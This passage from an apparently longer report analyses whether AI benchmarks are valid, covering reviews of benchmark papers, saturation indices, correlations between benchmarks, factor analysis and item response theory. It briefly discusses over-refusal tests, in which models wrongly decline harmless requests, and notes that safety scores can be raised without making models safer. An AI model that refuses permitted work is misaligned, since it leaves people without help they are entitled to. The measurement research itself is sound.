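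This criticism is harder to support against product studies, since the trials of Medly and LearnLM both measured more than pupils' performance on the exercises they did with the tutor. It applies more to research on AI at work, much of which, as Contractor and Reyes point out, measures people only while they have the AI. Such measurements are reasonable for studying how much work gets done, but they cannot show whether the workers are becoming more skilled.

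### When the help will always be available

An unaided exam is sometimes the wrong test. Few adults do long division without a calculator, and a school may reasonably decide that some skills matter only when used with a tool. Bastani and colleagues reply that a chatbot differs from a calculator because it covers a much wider range of intellectual work and often makes mistakes, which users need some skill to notice. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which weakens the second reason more than the first.

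Even if pupils will always have a chatbot, the practice scores from Turkey do not show that practising with one is better preparation. The control group practised without a chatbot, so the 13.7-point lead measures the benefit of having GPT Base while practising. Control pupils might gain as much, or more, if they got it the next day. To find out, researchers would have to test both groups with and without the chatbot, much as Shea and Morgan tested both of theirs in blocked and random order. A school preparing pupils for exams without devices could then use the unaided scores, and an employer who gives AI to all staff could use the aided ones.

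## What reviews of published AI benchmarks found

Developers and buyers compare AI models by benchmark scores, much as school districts compare curricula by test scores. Several research teams have tried to find out whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim, mostly by reading the papers that introduce them.

### Benchmarks for "general" ability

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised two very influential benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that tests whether a model can recognise objects. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) combines several tasks with English sentences, such as judging whether one sentence is a paraphrase of another. Researchers often treated higher scores on these benchmarks as progress towards general visual or language understanding.

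Raji and colleagues argued that no dataset can stand for an ability as open-ended as understanding language, because any dataset is finite and somebody has chosen what goes into it. Adding more tasks would not solve the problem. They compared such datasets to a museum in a children's book, which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits because it is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

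The makers of GLUE chose its language tasks by informally asking colleagues for ideas, rather than by sampling systematically from a defined set. They received 30 proposals and narrowed them to nine tasks, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. ImageNet's makers took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. In the 2011 version, about 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

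Yet in January 2021 Microsoft described its model's score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues' argument works well against claims like this one, but it doesn't count against narrower benchmarks, and they recommended testing models on concrete, well-defined tasks. Two famous examples are also too few to show how common the problem is.

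### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts and cut the number to 522. The team's 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 papers, the automatic screening had missed one of the nine that belonged in the review.

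For each paper, a reviewer recorded which attribute the authors wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed. The table shows some of the results.

| What the authors did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
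| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with those on similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |

Just under half of the definitions concerned attributes that experts define in different ways, such as harmlessness. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay about the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, but this conflates disputed definitions with unclear ones. A team can define a disputed word precisely, so that readers who prefer another meaning know that the benchmark may not suit them.

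Many of the tasks were not much like anything people use AI for. More than a quarter of the papers used only constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Reusing existing questions also has drawbacks. Contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles the same mathematics with larger numbers.

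The 53.4% figure for validity evidence reflects a loose standard, because it includes papers whose authors only argued that their tasks resembled real programming or reflected what users want. The review also counted 31.2% of papers as making comparisons with a more realistic setting, but most of these qualified because reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared benchmark scores with results from a more realistic setting. These comparisons are the closest thing to criterion evidence in the review.

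Reviewers judged that the claims matched the scope of the paper's own definition in 435 papers and exceeded it in 18. Some definitions may have been broad enough to cover almost any claim. Exaggeration can also come from people who cite the scores. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), gives the example of people who see a high score on multiple-choice medical exams and conclude that a model has a doctor's expertise.

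The review itself has a reliability problem. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and they agreed on whether a paper defined what it was measuring in only 54% of cases. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. They also agreed in 54% of cases on whether a paper offered evidence of validity, although that question had more than two possible answers, so chance agreement would be lower. Another team could easily get figures quite different from the review's 78.2% and 53.4%. Bean and colleagues report no agreement figure for the use of statistics, but it is easier to determine whether a paper contains error bars than whether it contains a definition.

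### Mathematical reasoning in GSM8K

Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, to illustrate the eight recommendations they drew from the review. They describe its construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers, and a model gets a mark if its final answer exactly matches the correct one.

A problem of this kind might read, "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many are left?" The correct answer is 24, a quarter of the 12 × 8 = 96 rolls. A model that plans the solution correctly but works out 12 × 8 as 92 answers 23 and gets no marks, while a model that just multiplies the 8 by the 3 in "three quarters" answers 24 and gets full marks.

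GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator because they knew that arithmetic could interfere with a test of reasoning. The calculator is not part of the benchmark, so other teams may test their models without one. The makers also wrote that the problems are difficult partly because they require reading comprehension. A wrong answer may therefore reflect weak reading, arithmetic or reasoning.

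Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems. A high score is not good evidence of logical reasoning in general, because GSM8K includes no proofs and its scoring does not cover the steps that led to the answer.

### Other reviews

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 studies criticizing AI benchmarks, published from 2014 to 2024, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They started with well-known critiques and followed the references and citations to find more. They grouped the criticisms into nine categories, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, commercial pressure and the gaming of results.

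One study examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays. It scored well, but many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest drain to treat the condition, and the model had learned to recognise the drain. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%. Another study compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians requested most urgently.

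Eriksson and colleagues looked specifically for criticism, so their review is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how often it does. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks that the makers had specified in advance, and only 34% stated which risks they left out.

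Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which give a rude remark the same weight as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 came with a principled reason for the levels chosen.

### Missing evidence and bad tests

Reading papers can reveal that a benchmark lacks definitions or evidence, but it cannot establish that the benchmark fails to measure its construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) overlooks this when it cites the 445-benchmark review and concludes that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A poorly documented benchmark may still rank models correctly, just as a teacher's hurried quiz may measure subtraction well even if she never wrote down why she chose the questions. Conversely, a team may define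 reasoning carefully and report its margins of error, yet its benchmark may fail to measure reasoning because the models have memorised the answers. The review does imply that people have little reason to rely on an undocumented benchmark until somebody has checked how its scores behave.

The benchmarks in the 445 papers may also differ from those that AI companies rely on. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. GSM8K, which they use as an example, was itself released as a preprint, not at one of the six conferences. Eriksson and colleagues also cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority of which came into wide use.

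Prominent benchmarks also have gaps. Eriksson and colleagues cite another study, which examined 24 leading language model benchmarks. Only four included scripts for replicating the results, and the makers of at most ten had repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance.

### Saturated benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, collected 190 benchmark names from 61 official reports by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They discarded unsuitable benchmarks and added others from research papers, ending up with 60. They then used public leaderboards to check whether each benchmark could still separate the five best models.

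A benchmark is called saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score that seems achievable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the first got four problems wrong and the fifth got nine. With so few errors, a couple of ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key can change the order. One of these models may be far better than another at harder mathematics, but MATH-500 has too few problems hard enough to show the difference.

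A saturated benchmark also has little effective weight in an average of several benchmarks. If every leading model scores about 99% on it, their ranking depends on the other benchmarks.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance:

R = (first score − fifth score) ÷ standard error of the difference

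saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to chance variation. For MATH-500, the gap is 1 percentage point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis, they replaced the number of items with its square root, which for MATH-500 is about 22 instead of 500. With all 500 items, the standard error would be about 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which falls in their "low" category, although chance could still explain a 1-point gap. When they recalculated the index with the full number of items, the order of the 60 benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only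 18% stayed in the same category.

The index also does not measure whether scores are near the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because a better model could still score clearly higher. "Nearly half saturated" therefore means that the best models had similar scores on nearly half of the benchmarks, whether or not those scores were near the ceiling.

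The evidence on what causes saturation is less clear. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the difference could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

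Saturation can also be a good sign. If a benchmark is a valid test of school arithmetic and all the leading models get nearly every question right, they have probably mastered the subject. A buyer who needs only school arithmetic can then choose the cheapest of them, but finding the best model for harder mathematics requires a harder test.

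## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Scores can supply some of the validity evidence that benchmark papers leave out. Two benchmarks that measure the same construct should rank AI models in much the same order, and the rankings should agree less when the constructs differ. Several research teams have checked this by comparing the scores of dozens or thousands of models.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

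In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect method effects. Researchers measure at least two constructs ("traits"), each in at least two formats ("methods"), and put the correlations between all the tests in a table.

Suppose a school tests reading comprehension and logic, each with a multiple-choice test and an essay test. The table shows how the six pairs of tests might correlate if the tests are valid, and how they might correlate if scores depend mostly on skill with the format.

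| Pair of tests | Valid tests | Method effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by multiple choice, reading by essay | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Logic by multiple choice, logic by essay | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Reading and logic, both by multiple choice | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Reading and logic, both by essay | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Reading by multiple choice, logic by essay | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reading by essay, logic by multiple choice | 0.24 | 0.08 |

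These figures assume that each score is the sum of a construct part, a format part and random error, and that skill at one format is unrelated to skill at the other. For the valid tests, the construct accounts for 60% of the variation in scores and the format for 10%, and the two constructs, reading and logic, correlate at 0.4. Two reading tests in different formats correlate at 0.60, and a reading test and a logic test in the same format correlate at 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.34. For the tests with a method effect, the construct accounts for 20% of the variation and the format for 60%.

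When tests are valid, those of the same construct correlate well across formats, they correlate better than tests of different constructs do, and sharing a format raises the correlation only a little. The tests in the right-hand column fail all three criteria, but a school that gave only the two multiple-choice tests could not know this. It would see a correlation of 0.68 and might conclude that reading and logic are nearly the same ability.

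### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models. They grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under labels such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, then compared correlations within and between labels. They could not fill in a complete matrix because benchmark makers do not test every construct in every format. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models.

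The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis, leaving 48. Four of the eight were saturated, and scores on the other four depended heavily on whether a model gave its answer in the expected form. For one of these, bAbI, their instructions asked for a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

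Scores on a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with scores on a knowledge benchmark as with scores on another reasoning benchmark. For every capability label except summarisation, the average correlation between benchmarks that shared the label was no higher than the average between benchmarks with different labels.

Answers to individual questions gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues compared two ways of predicting held-out answers, one using a single ability estimate per model and the other using a separate estimate for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate estimates improved this score by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning.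 Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks.

Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often correlated weakly with others that had the same label, and some pairs labelled refusal, bias or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. On average, correlations within a label were 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks. The difference was larger among later models (0.38) than among those released before October 2024 (0.21), so older models do not explain it. A buyer looking for the least biased model may therefore choose a different one depending on which bias benchmark they use.

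### The influence of answer format

Desai and colleagues also looked for method effects by testing whether benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlate more strongly when they share a concept or when they share a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must exactly match a reference answer, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient for a shared format (0.275) was about twice that for a shared concept (0.138). When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

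These figures probably overstate the effect of format. A language model grades every refusal test in this comparison except the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, and it grades no other kind of test. A regression can therefore hardly separate the effect of format from the effect of testing refusal. Separating them would require several reasoning tests graded by a language model and several multiple-choice refusal tests.

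The exception, SG-Bench, tests the same safety construct in more than one format. The model rankings from its multiple-choice version were closer to those from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from the free-answer refusal tests. This is consistent with a method effect, although it is only one case.

Bias benchmarks come closer to a complete matrix because several score gender and race separately. If gender bias and racial bias are distinct constructs, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with the average correlation 0.72 higher for gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Some of that correlation may be real, because a model that avoids one kind of stereotype may avoid others too. But that would not explain why gender scores from different benchmarks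 correlate so weakly.

### BBQ and over-refusal

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One item reads, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The choices are Maria, John and "not answerable", and the last is correct because nothing in the passage shows who is strong.

When a BBQ question leaves out the information needed to answer it, a model that associates strength with men may choose John, but so may a model that fails to detect that the information is missing. Suppose one model always chooses the stereotyped person on these questions, and another picks one of the two people at random. Both get 0% of them right, although only the first is biased. BBQ also has a bias score, but companies report accuracy more often.

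Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy had an average absolute correlation 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that a stronger correlation with reasoning is easy to reach, and the result does not show that the other benchmarks measure bias any better. Still, a developer could probably raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making it any less prone to stereotypes. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark result that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5, and the only one that Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6.

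A fairness test from another benchmark, DecodingTrust, has a different fault. The model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, based on details such as age, education, race and gender, and is penalised if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual income inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. Scores on this test correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the correlation with other bias benchmarks.

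Scores on refusal and over-refusal tests diverged largely as the tests' makers intended. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the refusal tests and zero on the over-refusal tests. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both, and the average correlation between them was −0.42, so models that did better on one kind tended to do worse on the other.

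A single trait, caution, could produce a negative correlation by raising one score and lowering the other, so the correlation does not prove that the tests measure two constructs. If caution alone determined both scores and the tests were free of error, the correlation would be −1. The actual figure leaves developers considerable room to improve both scores, although disagreement among the refusal tests also pulls the average towards zero. One over-refusal test, OR-Bench, was also clearly distinct from capability tests. Its average correlation with other over-refusal tests was at least 0.52 higher than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

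### Factor analysis and the general factor

Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks without first removing whatever makes some models better at nearly everything. Factor analysis is a way to estimate that common part. It looks for a few unobserved dimensions, or factors, that could explain a whole table of correlations. With one factor, the model is

score on a benchmark = loading × level on the factor + a part specific to that benchmark

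If all the quantities are in standard deviations, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. In practice, researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations. If the second and third benchmarks correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.56, researchers would need another factor to represent what else those two share.

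A general factor is a factor on which every test loads substantially. Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904, after finding that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Early studies of language models found the same pattern. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models, and in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported 0.73 across 591 models. Burnell's team also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, grouped with reasoning tasks. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks ranked models much as a general capability score did, so a developer could appear to make a model safer by making it more capable.

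### Removing the effect of model size

Larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so a general factor might simply reflect size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve recalling facts from a list correlated at 0.93, while a task on judging statements about sports and one on working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

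For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The curves accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores. Kearns then took the differences between the models' actual and predicted scores and correlated them between tasks. The average correlation was 0.48, down from 0.64 before this adjustment for size. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between tasks, but models that scored higher than predicted on one task still tended to do so on others.

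Kearns also makes a stronger claim, that a general factor in such data is "illusory" and best understood as a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the leading factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which takes size into account and converts the scores to a log-odds scale, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. A model that used the converted scores without size gave 41% and 37%, so the fall from 72% came with the change of scale, and adding size made almost no difference.

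The preferred factor model has three main factors, all of which rise with the size of the AI model. The first is strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tasks such as keeping track of objects that people repeatedly swap. Each factor begins to rise at a larger size than the one before. This pattern is consistent with several abilities that grow with scale at different rates, but also with a single ability that grows steadily and tasks that differ mainly in difficulty.

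### Economic benchmarks on a recent leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates in place of model size, which companies often do not publish for their leading models. The data came from a leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis and included 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they resemble paid work or tasks done with software tools. These included GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and τ³-Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank.

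Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79 among the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The strongest dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the second was weaker than the second dimension often found in random data of the same size. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

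Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark's scores, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor analysis. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so the effect of release date on the factor's share is very uncertain.

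When Zhu extracted three factors from the adjusted scores, the four economic benchmarks grouped together on one of them. But AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks. So even if the factor is real, it is a doubtful measure of economic ability.

Zhu also tested whether several factors could predict scores on an economic benchmark better than one overall average. Zhu used the other 11 economic benchmarks to predict scores on each one, for configurations held back from the analysis. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81% and reduced the typical error from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The improvement was small but larger than chance would readily explain.

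That result came from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Another linear method gave the same result. But two methods based on decision trees, which repeatedly split models into groups by their scores, predicted less accurately from three factors than from the average. There is some reason to trust the linear methods more, because the tree methods were less accurate even with the average, and 96 configurations give them little data to split. However, Zhu had not chosen a method in advance.

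Even if the linear methods are right, the improvement does not show that economic benchmarks measure something special. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. And when Zhu predicted GDPval, the predictors included the other three economic benchmarks. A stricter test would predict all four from the academic benchmarks alone.

### Working question by question

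A benchmark's total can hide questions that measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, a method that the research institute released in September 2026, analyses the answers to separate questions. Ai2 applied it to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The method extends item response theory to more than one ability. With two, a simple version is

log-odds of success = a₁ × first ability + a₂ × second ability + easiness

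where a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the question depends on each ability. Ai2 did not tell the program what any benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

BBQ scores were more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. Desai and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method, which makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the statistical method used.

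HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Scores on its ordinary requests, such as writing an email to steal bank details, and on requests that came with extra context depended mainly on safety. Scores on its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, depended much less on safety. A company could therefore raise its model's HarmBench score by improving how the model handles song lyrics, without making it any less willing to write the email.

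WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Ai2 counted refusals and wrong answers as the safer outcome, and models with stronger general reasoning scored worse. A model can therefore score well because it refuses to answer or because it can't answer correctly. In Desai and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, so its low accuracy is a poor measure of its ability to answer them.

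The number of dimensions depends partly on which benchmarks researchers include. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found three dimensions: strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm. BenchMIRT has only two dimensions, with no separate one for over-refusal. This may be why performance on harmless requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark appeared to depend on general reasoning, whereas Desai and colleagues found that over-refusal tests were quite distinct from capability tests.

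Statistical analysis also doesn't identify what the dimensions it finds represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) confirmed that one dimension is not enough for HarmBench, but could not establish what the additional dimensions represent. Researchers have to read the questions and propose an explanation, and others may interpret them differently.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often doesn't meet the conditions that psychologists developed these methods for. A school exam may have thousands of pupils and 50 questions, while BenchMIRT had 100 models and 34,000 questions. Many models are also closely related, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated test-takers would. The questions may not be independent either. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models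 and found that results on some leaderboard questions are more strongly correlated than the models' abilities can explain, as might happen if several questions shared a template.

### What high and low correlations can mean

Two otherwise unrelated traits can correlate strongly if both increase over time. Among primary-school children, for example, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Suppose that newer AI models score higher in both coding and biology, and that release date accounts for 64% of the variation in each score. Even if the two scores were unrelated among models released at the same time, they would correlate at 0.64 across all the models, and a factor analysis could produce a strong general factor.

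If newer models are better because they have more of a single general ability, subtracting the effect of date or size removes part of what researchers want to measure. A lower correlation afterwards therefore does not show whether such an ability exists. Kearns and Zhu both acknowledge that their data are observational and cannot show what causes the scores to rise together.

An experiment would be more informative than a correlation. Researchers could train copies of one model on biology only and test whether their coding scores also improved. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's experiment on the equals sign used the same logic. If biology training left coding scores unchanged, the two abilities would be at least partly separate, even if their scores were strongly correlated on a leaderboard.

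Weak correlations are just as ambiguous. One of the benchmarks may be badly made, for example because its marking program rejects correct answers in the wrong format. Or the construct may have several parts that are not strongly correlated. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and it can be useful even if a baby's score on one sign is a poor predictor of the others. Safety may also have parts that vary separately. A model may refuse to help with weapons but reveal private information, and tests of the two should then give different results. Deleting the questions that correlate poorly with the rest could leave a benchmark that covers only one part of safety.

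### How often the order of two models changes

Applying the earlier formula to each average correlation above gives a rough estimate of how many pairs change order. The estimates are rough because these are averages of rank correlations and the scores are not all normally distributed.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks | 0.79 | 21% |
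| Kearns, 19 tasks | 0.64 | 28% |
| Kearns, after removing the effect of size | 0.48 | 34% |
| Desai and colleagues, refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | 64% |

On Zhu's leaderboard, switching from one benchmark to another would reverse the order of about one in five pairs of models. Judging by Kearns's figures, reversals are probably more common between models of the same size, at about one pair in three. Switching between a refusal test and an over-refusal test is more likely than not to reverse a pair's order.

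Buyers usually choose between models that are on sale at the same time, so the agreement that comes from release dates doesn't help them much. If date accounts for half of the variation in each of Zhu's benchmarks, as it does for the leading factor, the correlation among models released at the same time would be about

(0.79 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.58

and about 30% of pairs would change order. The share for individual benchmarks may be lower than half, which would make reversals slightly less common.

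When two models have nearly equal scores on one benchmark, the chance that another benchmark reverses their order is close to 50%, as calculated earlier. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 is therefore good evidence that a model near the top of one benchmark will also outscore a model near the bottom when both take a different benchmark, but it gives a buyer little help in choosing between the top two.

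## What happens to scores and rankings when a benchmark is altered

Researchers can also test a benchmark by changing it while keeping the models fixed. If a score measures a construct, it should stay the same when the changes don't affect that construct. For example, a model that can work out how many of a baker's 96 rolls are left should do as well when the question is about a florist's 96 tulips.

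Suppose model A scores 90% on a benchmark and model B scores 85%. If they score 80% and 75% on a new version, the old scores were a poor guide to how many such problems either model can solve, but A is still ahead. If they score 76% and 79%, the comparison has reversed. The fall in both scores matters to a hospital that needs a model to be right 85% of the time, but somebody choosing between A and B only cares about a change of order.

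### New questions of the same kind

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. According to Koyejo's essay *Compass and certificate*, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Recht's team attributed the fall to the new pictures being slightly harder, not to years of competition on the old ones.

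A lower score on new items may mean that models had memorised the old ones or just that the new ones are harder. Researchers at Scale AI tried to rule out the second explanation in 2024 when they wrote GSM1k, a set of over a thousand new problems modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They matched the two sets on features such as the number of steps in a solution and how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Uneven drops like these can reverse a comparison. A model that leads by 5 points on GSM8K and loses 8 on GSM1k would end up 3 points behind a rival that loses nothing.

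Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, recounts a more abrupt case. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems posted on the programming contest site Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy ones posted later.

Roig's own benchmark, from the company Kamiwaza AI, has 19 templates for office tasks such as finding total sales in a database. A program fills each template 30 times with random values and files to make 570 new items. Roig tested 35 model configurations, most of them eight times. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones, although they generally do on standard benchmarks. Memorised answers may have inflated the newer models' scores on standard benchmarks, but Roig's results can't show this, because querying a database is a different task from answering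 exam questions. To isolate memorisation, Roig would have had to compare fixed and random versions of the same tasks.

### Reworded and renumbered questions

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, turned GSM8K problems into templates so that the numbers could change while the reasoning stayed the same. Roig reports that scores varied noticeably when only the numbers changed. Performance fell by up to 65% when the problems included one added clause that sounded relevant but was not. In the baker's problem, such a clause might be "five of the rolls are smaller than the rest." The answer is still 24, but a model that uses every number it is given may subtract the five.

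New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and the extra clause tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant information. Most people would count that skill as part of mathematical reasoning. If it is, GSM8K underrepresented the construct and the new version is the better test. The models tested date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, so the 65% figure can't be used to predict how they would do.

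Rewording a benchmark seems to change models' scores more than their order. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) ranked a set of open-weight (publicly downloadable) models on GSM8K and on GSM-plus-mini, which consists of altered GSM8K problems. Those two rankings were consistent, but the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, were not.

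Stable results after rewording are only weak evidence that a benchmark measures the right construct. Changing the numbers in the subtraction-copying test described earlier would hardly change pupils' scores, but the test would still measure handwriting.

### A different answer format

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave models the same questions in two formats. The questions came from ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Both benchmarks normally use a "cloze" format, in which a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of four answers as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four answers and the model picks one.

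The team tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 by fitting the equation

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log compute − c) + θ × N

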